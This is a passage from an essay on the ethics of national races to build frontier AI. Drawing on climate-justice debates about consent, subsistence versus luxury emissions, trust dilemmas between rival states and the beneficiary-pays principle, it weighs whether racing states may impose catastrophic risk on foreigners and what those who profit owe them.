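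The two cases differ when we consider the whole population. If 20 million people each face a yearly risk of 1 in 1,700 of dying from heat, around 12,000 of them will die in a typical year. If an AI catastrophe instead has a 1 in 1,700 chance each year of killing all 20 million, the risk to each person and the expected number of deaths are the same, but in almost every year nobody dies. A racing state can therefore reasonably hope that nobody will die, even though an emitter imposing the same individual risk can be practically certain that some people will.

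This difference makes it easier to prove that emitters have done harm, but it doesn't seem to weaken each person's complaint about AI, since each faces the same chance of death. Condemning the emitter but excusing an AI racer who happens to harm nobody would require the crude view that a risk is wrong only if somebody gets hurt, which would also excuse a speeding driver who hits nobody.

But we should be careful about applying climate ethics to a danger that might kill everyone, because most of the ideas the analogy borrows were developed for less extreme damage. McLaughlin notes that philosophers of climate justice have rarely discussed extinction. He attributes this to their usual idealising assumption that states will keep warming within a permissible limit, which would prevent the most extreme outcomes. McLaughlin thinks states' persistent failure to cut emissions is a reason to revisit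 that assumption.

### Asking the passengers

A risk is much easier to justify if the people who face it have agreed to it. In Häggström's story of the taxi and the rising drawbridge, the driver asks the family's permission before he tries the jump, which endangers four people. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 and had asked very few, if any, of the eight billion people a rogue AI might kill. The family also knows that the chance of a fatal crash is 1%, but nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model.

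Häggström thinks that each of these differences gives Altman more reason for restraint than the taxi driver has. The lack of permission clearly does, but the larger stakes are a less certain reason, because a useful model could also do far more good than saving a family five minutes.

In medicine, a patient must understand the risks of an operation and agree to it. If eight billion people each had the same right to refuse a new AI model, a single refusal would block it. Häggström points out that this rule would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks we shouldn't call a weaker rule "informed consent", because individuals couldn't opt out.

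Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit projects that affect whole societies. He still thinks AI companies need the population's collective consent, given democratically, both because of the risk of catastrophe and because advanced AI could transform work and the rest of society even if nothing went badly wrong.

His proposal is harder to apply to foreigners, because elections are national. If Americans held a well-informed election about AI and voted to race, they would at most have accepted the risk for themselves. In Häggström's story, a ship is waiting to pass the bridge. Suppose the taxi might fall on the ship. Even if everyone in the taxi wanted to jump, they couldn't consent for the ship's crew.

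### A say for people without a vote

Foreigners can express a view by signing a petition. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Signatures don't show whether everyone else consents, but they make it harder for a racing state to presume that people abroad would agree if asked. The statement also doesn't specify which public must support lifting the ban, and if Americans' support alone were enough, Kenyans would still have no say.

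Governments could consent on behalf of their people, as they do when they sign treaties. But the United Nations panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Most governments also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Even government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share, so a government's consent might not be well informed.

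In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all countries. According to a UN briefing, the first session was set for 6–7 July 2026 in Geneva. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that governments, companies, scientists and others use it to exchange evidence and experience, not to negotiate binding treaties. The Dialogue lasts two days a year and received no new money from the UN's regular budget.

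Before the dialogue's first session, Camelli and de Mooij warned against filling it with scripted national statements. They proposed regional consultations, written submissions and targets for balanced participation, so that it would also represent people who don't build AI. They want the dialogue to produce, over several years, a roadmap for governments to negotiate, including a common framework for testing frontier models.

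Wider participation would give other countries a voice, but they still couldn't stop a dangerous model. Common testing would help more, because governments would know what they were objecting to. It would also be a step towards the shared institutions that Haines thinks could make imposing risks on foreigners acceptable.

Real consent requires some power to refuse. If every country had a veto, one government could block a project that everyone else wanted, or sell its approval. A less demanding rule might let states exceed an agreed level of risk only with the approval of two-thirds of governments, representing two-thirds of the world's people. People in outvoted countries would still face a danger their governments had rejected, but citizens who are outvoted at home are in a similar position. A more serious problem is that a dictator's vote is poor evidence of what his people want. The United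 States and China would also have to accept the rule, which would limit a technology that each hopes will put it ahead.

Foreigners who use AI can't count on keeping its benefits, which weakens the argument that using it shows they agree to the risks. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government suspended access by all foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June 2026. It may have had good security reasons. But a government can cut foreigners off from a model much more easily than it can protect them from one that nobody controls.

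## Need, luxury and fear of a rival

A strong enough reason can justify endangering people without their consent. An ambulance driver, for example, may go through a red light although the other drivers haven't agreed to it. Emitters have sometimes had such a reason, since some of the coal they burned kept people from freezing. Supporters of the AI race mostly appeal to a different reason, the fear that if their country slows down, a rival will dominate it.

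### Emissions people need

Economists often recommend cutting emissions wherever that costs least, and it may well be cheaper to stop a poor family cooking with kerosene than to redesign an American car. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), Shue objected that this approach ignores what the emissions are for. He distinguished subsistence emissions, which people need in order to survive or live decently, from luxury emissions, and argued that nobody should have to give up subsistence emissions so that others can keep luxury ones. His later *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* explains the practical worry behind this argument, that carbon markets would leave people who could afford only fossil fuels unable to afford any energy.

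Emissions usually count as subsistence emissions only if they meet a vital need that can't reasonably be met with fewer emissions. If a family burns coal for warmth, those emissions no longer count once the family can afford clean heating. Rich people have some subsistence emissions too, such as those from heating a hospital in Chicago.

A need can also justify an act without cancelling the debt that the act creates. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin during a blizzard and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. She is justified in doing this, but most of us think she should pay for the furniture afterwards. Similarly, a rich person who can't reasonably avoid some of her emissions may still owe something to the people those emissions harm.

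### Needs and luxuries in AI

Shue's distinction is about emissions, but some uses of frontier AI fit it easily. Medicine is the best candidate for a need. Amodei (2026), who runs the American AI company Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slower progress would mean more deaths, many of them abroad. Prestige is the clearest luxury, since a government that wants the world's best model to boast about has no claim to endanger anyone. Economic growth is a need where it lifts people out of hunger, but much closer to a luxury in a rich place like California.

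The second half of the definition is a bigger problem for the racers. A doctor may need an AI system that reads scans, but she probably doesn't need the world's most capable general-purpose model six months before a more careful developer would have built it. To justify racing by its medical benefits, someone would have to show that people would die because of the delay and that safer systems couldn't save them. Amodei himself now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. So someone can expect a great deal from medical AI and still think it doesn't justify developing AI as fast as possible.

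Luxuries are also harder to cut first in AI than in emissions. A person can give up a sports car and keep her stove, but a single frontier model may write advertisements, help to diagnose cancer and find flaws in military software. Developers cannot train only the part that helps cancer patients. The distinction between need and luxury therefore applies better to the speed of development than to individual uses of AI, and we should ask whether anyone vitally needs the next model now rather than later.

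According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, India and many other countries in the global South care most about who can use frontier models and on what terms. By Shue's reasoning, these poorer countries would have a strong complaint if a treaty to slow the race made AI too expensive for their clinics while advertisers in rich countries kept using it.

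Poor countries' claim to AI is easier to meet than their claim to emissions. The atmosphere can take only so much more carbon dioxide, so each tonne that poor people emit leaves less for everyone else. A clinic in Malawi that uses an existing model takes very little from a hospital in Boston, and probably adds almost nothing to the danger of losing control of AI. The needs of poor countries therefore support sharing reasonably safe models widely, and perhaps building modest ones at home in case a supplier cuts off access, but not racing to build more capable ones.

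### The case for staying ahead

A state that gives up luxury emissions loses some income, but many supporters of racing think a state that slowed its AI development could lose its independence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted that countries that have superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't." On this view, superintelligence could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent, and whoever built it first could then dictate terms to everyone else.

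Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make AI safer. A country with a comfortable lead could use some of it for careful testing, which a country only weeks ahead would not dare to do. This version of the argument is probably the most attractive to everyone else, because they would benefit from the testing too. But it only works if the leader slows down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

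The fear of China may also be exaggerated. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, because factories, energy and alliances also matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that China is racing to superintelligence. It points out that much of the talk of a race comes from the American technology industry, and that groups with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before.

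Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei first called for a slower pace, his own company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies that profit from a fear can still be right about it, but a government that endangers billions of people because of that fear should have better evidence than their word.

### Self-defence and bystanders

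If the fear is justified, racing looks a bit like self-defence. Some philosophers have defended subsistence emissions in the same way, and *Justifying Subsistence Emissions* (Vance 2021) explains why this doesn't work. You may shoot someone who attacks you with a knife. But suppose you fall gravely ill in a sealed room with an innocent man, and can save yourself only by making a medicine that gives off a deadly gas. Vance thinks you may not make it, because the man poses no threat to you. The victims of climate change also pose no threat to the people whose emissions harm them.

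Vance does think subsistence emissions are permissible, but only because one person's emissions make no perceptible difference, and a superpower can't use that defence.

American and Chinese leaders may each see the other country as the attacker, but Kenya is like the innocent man, so self-defence doesn't answer its complaint. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the gas is certain to kill and the race is not. Most people would let you shoot an attacker at a one in a million risk of hitting a bystander, but hardly anyone would at a risk of one in two. Kenyans might also prefer American domination to Chinese domination, in which case they would gain something from an American victory.

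Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a threatened state has a selfish reason to take a terrible risk. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if they don't. Suppose they also regard a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control. Building it then cuts the chance of a disaster for the United States from 20% to 10%.

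The figures are very different for a country that fears only a loss of control. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control of any superintelligence it built. Such a country then faces a 2% risk if the United States holds back and a 10% risk if the United States goes ahead. American restraint would make the country less safe only if China were more than 50% likely to lose control.

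Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton put humanity first when he discussed whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. They add that states don't have to be this selfless to cooperate, because the AI race is dangerous enough to give them selfish reasons to do so.

### Free riding and trust

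A selfish state has good reason to keep emitting whatever other countries do. It keeps most of the benefits of its own emissions but suffers only part of the damage, and it gains from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes any itself. Economists call this free riding. Such a state does best when everyone else cuts emissions and it doesn't. But if all states think this way, they all end up worse off than if they had all made cuts. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

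Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as its rival does, though many people assume that it too is a prisoner's dilemma. The trust column below shows Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, and the last column changes just one of them to produce a prisoner's dilemma.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff in a trust dilemma | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
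|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 2 | 11 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

Let $p$ be the chance that the rival holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth $10p$ on average and racing is worth $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$. Holding back is better whenever $p$ is more than one ninth, so a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth $1 + 10p$, which is always more than $10p$, so racing is better however confident the state is.

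The disagreement is therefore about whether winning alone would be better than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' own assumptions that it would be much worse. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, the rival has a strong reason to attack before the system is ready. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control. Even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end American democracy.

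This is a good reply to people who want to race to protect democracy. It is less likely to persuade a leader who expects to be one of the few in charge. How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back also depends heavily on the payoffs. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, holding back would make sense only if the rival were at least 50% likely to do the same.

Katzke and Futerman also think states could check whether others were keeping an agreement. A superintelligence project would need huge data centres visible to satellites, and they expected it to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. The second point now looks doubtful, because Amodei reports that AI models are increasingly helping to build the next generation, so superintelligence may well be developed using commercial models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that better algorithms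 could eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Checks that worked for ten years could still be worth having, though, and in a trust dilemma they don't have to be perfect.

### A model with two states

Roussel and colleagues' May 2026 model, in which two states each race or pause, shows how the same race can be a trust dilemma in some conditions and not in others. It has four main variables:

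- The capability gap, $\Delta$, is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage, $W$, is 0 if the loser does as well as the winner and 1 if the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, $C$, is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- The technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, reflects doubts about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or extra speed affects who wins.

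The 15% risk of catastrophe, a rough figure based on surveys of experts, applies only if the winner raced. A state that pauses and still wins causes none. If both states do the same thing, the leader's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}},$$

which is 50% if they are level. Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a state's lead.

Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything ($W = 1$) and $\sigma$ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If one of them races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and racing is worth

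$$0.818 \times (0.85 - 0.15C) \approx 0.695 - 0.123C.$$

This is more than 0.5 as long as $C$, the harm from a catastrophe, is below about 1.6. Each state will then race even if it is certain that the other will pause. A similar calculation shows that if $C$ is above about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. In between, each does whatever it expects the other to do.

The pattern changes when one state is far ahead. With the same values of $W$ and $\sigma$, the formulas give these ranges for $C$:

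| Roussel and colleagues' name | What the states do | Level states | Leader 90% likely to win if both do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

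Losing safely is worth 0 here, so a state that would rather suffer a catastrophe than be dominated by a rival has a $C$ of zero or less, and will race. But a government doesn't have to be fanatical to race. When the states are level, they also race if $C$ is 1, meaning they think going from defeat to catastrophe is as bad as going from victory to defeat.

A state might race less readily if losing were less terrible. If $W$ falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states will pause together once $C$ reaches about 0.8 instead of 1.6. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore help prevent a race. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, because racing faster then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

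The model is probably too optimistic about pausing, because it assumes a pause would make superintelligence perfectly safe. Its states also choose only once and can't opt to continue more carefully. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but the team publishes its formulas, so anyone can try other numbers.

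For the rest of the world, the main problem is that $C$ covers only what each of the two racers would lose. A country outside the race can't win it, so if it doesn't care who does, it will want both states to pause, however little it would lose in a catastrophe. Suppose American leaders put $C$ at 0.5 when they count only American deaths. If they counted everyone's, the toll would be about 24 times as high. With nothing else changed, $C$ would be 12, and they would pause even if China raced.

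### Signs of restraint in late 2026

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss these dangers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

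None of this commits either country to slow down. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work, and the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Still, the talks make it harder to argue that an agreement is hopeless. Governments also have something to negotiate about, since the GCSP article finds that the major powers worry about much the same dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and systems that nobody can control.

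Karpf reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and a company can indeed drop a voluntary delay as soon as a competitor gets close. Six weeks is also very short. But Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, so Anthropic evidently didn't believe that a six-week delay would let them do so.

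In the same essay, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were verifiable and included China. We would expect this from someone in a trust dilemma, who will hold back if his rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would want to keep going even after China had stopped.

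### When fear is an excuse

Fear of a rival is a better excuse for endangering foreigners than the wish for a more comfortable life, but only under three conditions. There must be good evidence that the rival is racing and could use a lead to dominate others. Racing must reduce that danger by enough to justify the risk to people who threaten nobody. And there must be no safer way to reduce it by as much. A country that could protect itself by guarding its models against theft, or by staying slightly ahead at a slower pace, has no excuse for going faster.

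These conditions allow some racing. If China were close to building a system that would let it rule the world, and would not consider any agreement, the United States could probably go on developing AI, with as much care as the threat allowed. The same would be true of China if the positions were reversed. But the threat would excuse only the speed it required, not skipping cheap safety tests that take almost no time. And like the hiker who had to break into the cabin, a state that had to race might still owe something to the people it endangered.

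Fear of a rival doesn't remove the duty to seek an agreement. Suppose two neighbours in a terrace each keep explosives in the cellar because the other does, and an accident in either house would destroy the whole street. Each might be excused for not disarming first, but not for refusing to discuss disarming together, and the other residents can reasonably insist that they try. In 1651 the philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed a similar rule, that people should seek peace as long as they have any hope of achieving it, and may use any means to defend themselves only when they can't achieve it.

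A state that seriously seeks agreement has to offer terms it would accept in its rival's place, including inspections of its own data centres. It can also take some steps without waiting for its rival's answer. During the Cold War, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. For the same reason, each racing state has an interest in sharing methods for keeping AI under control. A state could reasonably hesitate to share methods that might also make a rival's AI more useful, but it has much less reason to keep the others secret.

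## Duties of those who benefit

Much of the money from the AI race goes to people who have no say in its pace. For example, a retired teacher's pension fund may own shares in an AI company, and a country that makes chips collects tax on the sales. Under the beneficiary pays principle, these beneficiaries may owe something to those the race endangers, even though they have endangered nobody themselves. Philosophers developed this principle in debates about discrimination, slavery, colonialism and emissions.

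### Gaining from another person's wrong

Duus-Otterstrom (2024) gives a simple case in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*. Andrew wants to impress Clare, who owns a café, so he spreads a false rumour that Betty's nearby café has rats. Betty's customers move to Clare's, and Clare only later finds out why. Dave's café gains just as many customers by chance, because a lightning strike has made the tree outside it unusually beautiful. Andrew ought to compensate Betty, but if he has no money, Clare seems to have a reason to help Betty that Dave doesn't.

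Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Andrew wronged Betty, and Clare gained from the wrong at Betty's expense.
2. Anyone who sincerely condemns a wrong must be willing to help undo its effects, as long as this doesn't leave her worse off than if the wrong had never happened.
3. Clare can undo some of the effects by giving Betty what she gained.
4. So if Andrew doesn't compensate Betty, Clare should, up to the amount she gained.

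The second premise comes from Butt's *On Benefiting from Injustice*. He thinks we make a mistake if we condemn an act as unjust but refuse to reverse its effects because they suit us. If Clare told Betty she was sorry but kept the money, Betty could fairly doubt that Clare meant it.

Butt also describes an island where each of four people needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year. One of them works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while the others grow just enough. Then one of the others secretly diverts the underground river to improve her harvest. Her plan goes wrong, ruining her own crop and a neighbour's but doubling the fourth person's harvest to 400 kilos. She dies, and the neighbour whose crop she ruined will starve without help. The hardest worker could most easily spare 200 kilos, but Butt thinks they should come from the person whose harvest doubled.

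The duty has two limits. If $G$ is Clare's gain, $L$ is Betty's loss and $P$ is what Andrew pays, Clare owes at most

$$\min(G,\; L - P).$$

Suppose Clare gained £10,000 and Betty lost £15,000. If Andrew pays Betty £8,000, Clare owes her at most £7,000. If he pays nothing, Clare owes her £10,000, and Betty is still £5,000 short.

Duus-Otterstrom gives another reason for Clare's duty. Andrew set out to benefit Clare, so his immoral plan succeeds for as long as she keeps the money. This reason applies only to people the wrongdoer meant to benefit, and Butt too thinks that such people should feel the duty most strongly. He observes that states often commit international wrongs to benefit their own nation. Neither discusses AI, but if a government wrongly endangers foreigners to enrich its citizens, those citizens are in Clare's position. Dutch taxpayers who gain because a local company sells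 chip-making machines are more like the islander with the lucky harvest.

### Enrichment without a culprit

Page (2012), in *Give it up for climate change*, applies the principle to states, arguing that those benefiting most from the activities that cause climate change should bear the greatest share of the cost of preventing it. In one version, wrongful enrichment, states owe only for gains from culpable acts. Page prefers another, unjust enrichment, in which states can owe even if nobody is to blame. If a bank pays your salary into my account by mistake, I have to give it back even though I did nothing wrong.

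Heyward (2021), in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?*, sets out three reasons Page gives why gains from emissions are unjust. Emitters trespassed, perhaps by accident, on an atmosphere that belongs to everyone. They also left later developers to choose between growing more slowly and harming future generations. And a state that keeps its gains seems to condone the damage. Page would exempt a state from payments that would cause it great hardship or threaten its just institutions.

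In *Benefiting at the Expense of Climate Change*, Page relies more on wrongful enrichment, which he thinks supports a powerful moral duty to give up profits from exploiting the atmosphere. He doubts that either version would support a claim in court.

The philosopher Brian Berkey objects that most versions of the principle cover only benefits from unjust acts, although people can benefit from injustice in other ways. For instance, someone may have far more than a fair share because of tax rules that nobody designed to be unfair. Berkey thinks we should ask whether a person benefits from injustice overall. A poor farmer who gained a little from one unjust act but lost a lot from others would then presumably owe nothing.

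The unjust enrichment version is useful for AI because a racing state may have an excuse. If a real danger from China justified some racing by the United States, Americans would still have gained from putting Kenyans at risk. On this version, they could owe Kenyans something without anyone having to prove their government was to blame.

### Gains nobody asked for

The philosopher Robert Fullinwider doubts that we can owe anything for benefits we didn't choose. He imagines that his neighbour has paid a company to resurface the neighbour's driveway. While Fullinwider is on holiday, an enemy of the neighbour tricks the company into resurfacing Fullinwider's driveway instead. Fullinwider thinks it would be generous to pay the neighbour, but that he has no duty to.

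Butt replies that the example seems convincing only because we think of the owner paying the full price. Suppose the work cost £500, and the owner would have refused it at that price but gladly paid £200. Charging him £500 would make him a victim too. But if he pays £200, he is no worse off than before the trick, and his neighbour gets some of the money back.

This seems right, but it shows how hard benefits are to measure. Only the owner knows what the driveway is worth to him, and he could tell a court that he liked the old one better. Butt accepts that this makes the duty difficult to enforce by law. Money is easier to measure, since almost nobody can claim not to have benefited from receiving it. The material gains of companies and peoples are easier too. So we could measure an AI company's dividends fairly well, but not what a chatbot is worth to a student in Lagos.

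It is also hard to say what would have happened without the wrong. Butt discusses an example of a student whom a law school unjustly rejects. If admitted, he would have become a prominent lawyer, but he never applies again and has a much worse career. Part of his loss is due to his own decision. Similarly, if an AI company wins an early lead by skipping safety tests and then works hard for ten years, only part of its fortune comes from the skipped tests.

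Many people who enjoyed the cheap electricity of the 1920s are dead, and Caney thinks it would be unfair to charge the living for all the past benefits. Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, reply that the living need give up only the benefits they enjoy themselves. Similarly, if two people have damaged your car and one refuses to pay, the other still owes his share. The problem is much smaller for AI because most people who have gained from it are alive.

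Other critics argue that Clare was simply lucky, as Dave was. The philosopher Axel Gosseries asks why the rich descendants of slave owners should owe more to the descendants of slaves than the even richer descendants of lucky industrialists do. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen goes further and, according to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, challenges the four best explanations of why innocent beneficiaries would owe anything.

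Barry and Kirby answer with the example of a law firm whose senior members make it harder for women to win promotion. Some men gain as a result, including men who had no part in it. It seems clear that these men should help the women at the firm. If they were merely lucky, they could fulfill their duty by instead helping anyone who had been unlucky, such as flood victims.

I find this example less persuasive than the café example, because the men at the firm might also have a duty as colleagues to oppose discrimination.

 

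Haydar and Øverland (2014) take a middle position in *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice*, arguing that innocent beneficiaries have a strong duty to give up their gains only if certain other factors are present. Butt himself accepts, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, that defenders of the principle must explain which cases create a duty. Benefiting alone is probably a fairly weak reason to pay. But many of the largest beneficiaries of the AI race chose their gains knowing the danger, as an investor does when she reads about it and buys more shares. Even Fullinwider thinks that people who knowingly profit from wrongs may have to bear some of the cost.

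### Whether the principle is needed

Heyward suspects that in climate policy the other two principles can serve the same purpose. Caney, for example, would limit what polluters owe to what they gained from emitting if they couldn't have known about the harm. Heyward replies that someone who hurts another person by accident should ask what she can reasonably do to help, not how much she gained, so the limit should depend on her ability to pay.

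Other writers would call on beneficiaries only after the polluters have paid what they can. Heyward asks why we should wait if the beneficiaries were never entitled to their gains. Page gives beneficiaries the main role, but his argument that they profited from using too much of the atmosphere seems to count equally against polluters. Heyward concludes that the choice is "double or quits", meaning that the beneficiary pays principle should either have equal standing with the polluter pays principle or be dropped.

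The objection is strong for the racing states. The United States and China create the danger, profit from it and can afford to pay, so all three principles apply to them. The beneficiary pays principle matters more for countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies supply the chip industry but mostly don't count as polluters. Under an ability to pay principle, the Netherlands would owe no more than an equally rich country that sells nothing to AI developers. If the Netherlands should pay more, the most likely reason is that it profits from the race.

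Heyward leaves the principle one distinctive role in climate policy, covering gains from warming itself. For example, a cold country may get milder winters whether or not it emitted much. The closest parallel in AI is probably a company that sells protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks and earns more as the danger grows. But charging the company for this gain would be unwise if it then sold less protection.

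García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, objects instead that holding beneficiaries responsible runs into the same two problems as holding polluters responsible. Many philosophers had turned to beneficiaries because polluters had two good defences: nobody could prove that emissions had caused a particular flood, and early emitters didn't know they were doing harm. But the principle requires beneficiaries of emissions to help people whom emissions harm, so we still have to know which floods emissions caused and which were natural. And people who have built their lives around a benefit may be as shocked by a demand to give it up as a polluter would be by a bill for old pollution.

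Barry and Kirby reply to the point about ignorance with an example. A village catches a great many fish and stores them in the snow, when nobody has any reason to think the river could run out. Then a village downstream starts to go hungry. The upstream villagers did nothing blameworthy, but they should plainly share the stored fish. García-Portela could accept this, since she argues only that such cases don't favour charging beneficiaries over charging polluters.

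Her point about expectations applies to AI. People who object to surprise bills usually accept that a chemical company must pay for pollution damage even if it took every precaution, because the company knew the rule before it started. A government could likewise announce now that it will claim part of the profits from the AI race and spend it on the people the race endangers. Anyone who invested afterwards would have little reason to complain. The longer governments wait, the more pensions and public budgets will depend on those profits.

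### Gains from AI and gains from racing

The people who gain from AI include shareholders, taxpayers in the racing states, people in chip-making countries and more than a billion users. But the supposed wrong is racing, and not every gain from AI comes from racing. A hospital that would have received the same diagnostic tool two years later from a more careful developer has gained only two years' use of it from the race. The race may account for nearly all the profit of a company that won its customers only by releasing a model before testing it properly.

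Barry and Kirby explain that Butt compares people's situation with one in which everyone had dealt with one another justly and by consent. An exploited worker may be better off than she would be without a job, but she hasn't benefited from the exploitation, because a fair employer would have paid her more. By the same reasoning, a Ugandan who uses a hastily tested model may not have benefited from the race, because in a fairer world she might have had a safer model and some say in the risk.

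Investors could also use this comparison to argue that without a race, AI companies would have spent less on competing and made more profit. Barry and Kirby discuss white-owned businesses in South Africa that said they would have done better without apartheid. Even if this was true, it seems wrong to conclude that the businesses owed nothing for the profits they made under it. Barry and Kirby therefore suggest that people can also count as beneficiaries if a process causes them to be in a good state, whether or not they would have been better off without it.

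Under that broader notion, almost every chatbot user would again be a beneficiary. Berkey's test would exclude most users in poor countries, because they have not benefited from injustice overall. It makes sense to start with large financial gains, which are easier to measure and mostly go to people who have lost much less from injustice.

### When the people at risk also benefit

A supporter of racing could argue that many of the people in danger have already been compensated, because they use AI. Shue's reply to the same argument about industrialisation is that poor countries paid for most of what they received. That reply only partly answers the argument about AI, because some AI is free and even paying customers may get far more value than they pay for.

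Benefits to the people someone puts at risk can reduce what that person owes them without making the original act permissible. Suppose a builder mends a family's leaking roof while they are asleep, using a method that has a 1% chance of bringing the house down. The roof holds, and the family is delighted. They can hardly demand much money from him, but he still had no right to risk their lives. If he could have used a safe method that took a week longer, the repair is an even weaker excuse.

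For the same reason, we shouldn't weigh every benefit of industry against the damage from emissions. The world could have had penicillin without sports cars, so penicillin doesn't offset the damage from their emissions. Likewise, we should weigh only the gains from racing to build AI against the danger of racing, not all the gains from AI.

The benefits also don't reach everyone in danger. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT was unavailable in Iran, Syria, Venezuela and several other countries in January 2025, and that people without computers or reliable internet may gain less from AI. A farmer who has never been online gets nothing directly from a chatbot, although she might benefit if her doctor uses one.

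The earlier made-up figures give a rough idea of how much difference the benefits could make. In that example, faster racing is worth $10,000 to each American and $1,000 to the average person in the world, while an added 0.1% risk of catastrophe costs each person an expected $5,000. Because the world average includes Americans, the average foreigner gains only about $600.

| | Average American | Average foreigner |
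|---|---|---|
| Benefit from faster racing | $10,000 | $600 |
| Expected loss from added risk | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Net result | $5,000 gain | $4,400 loss |

The benefit to foreigners reduces their loss by about an eighth, leaving a net loss of about $35 trillion, or $4,400 each. Americans' entire net gain is about $1.7 trillion, which would give each foreigner around $220. On these figures, beneficiaries couldn't make up for the race even if they gave away everything they had gained from it. The principle limits their duty to that amount, so the rest of the responsibility falls on those who impose the risk, and the best way to meet it would be to stop imposing it.

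Different figures could reverse the result. If the race added a risk of only 0.01%, the average foreigner's expected loss would be $500, and she would come out about $100 ahead. She would have little claim to compensation, though she could still object that nobody asked for her consent.

### Paying before any harm

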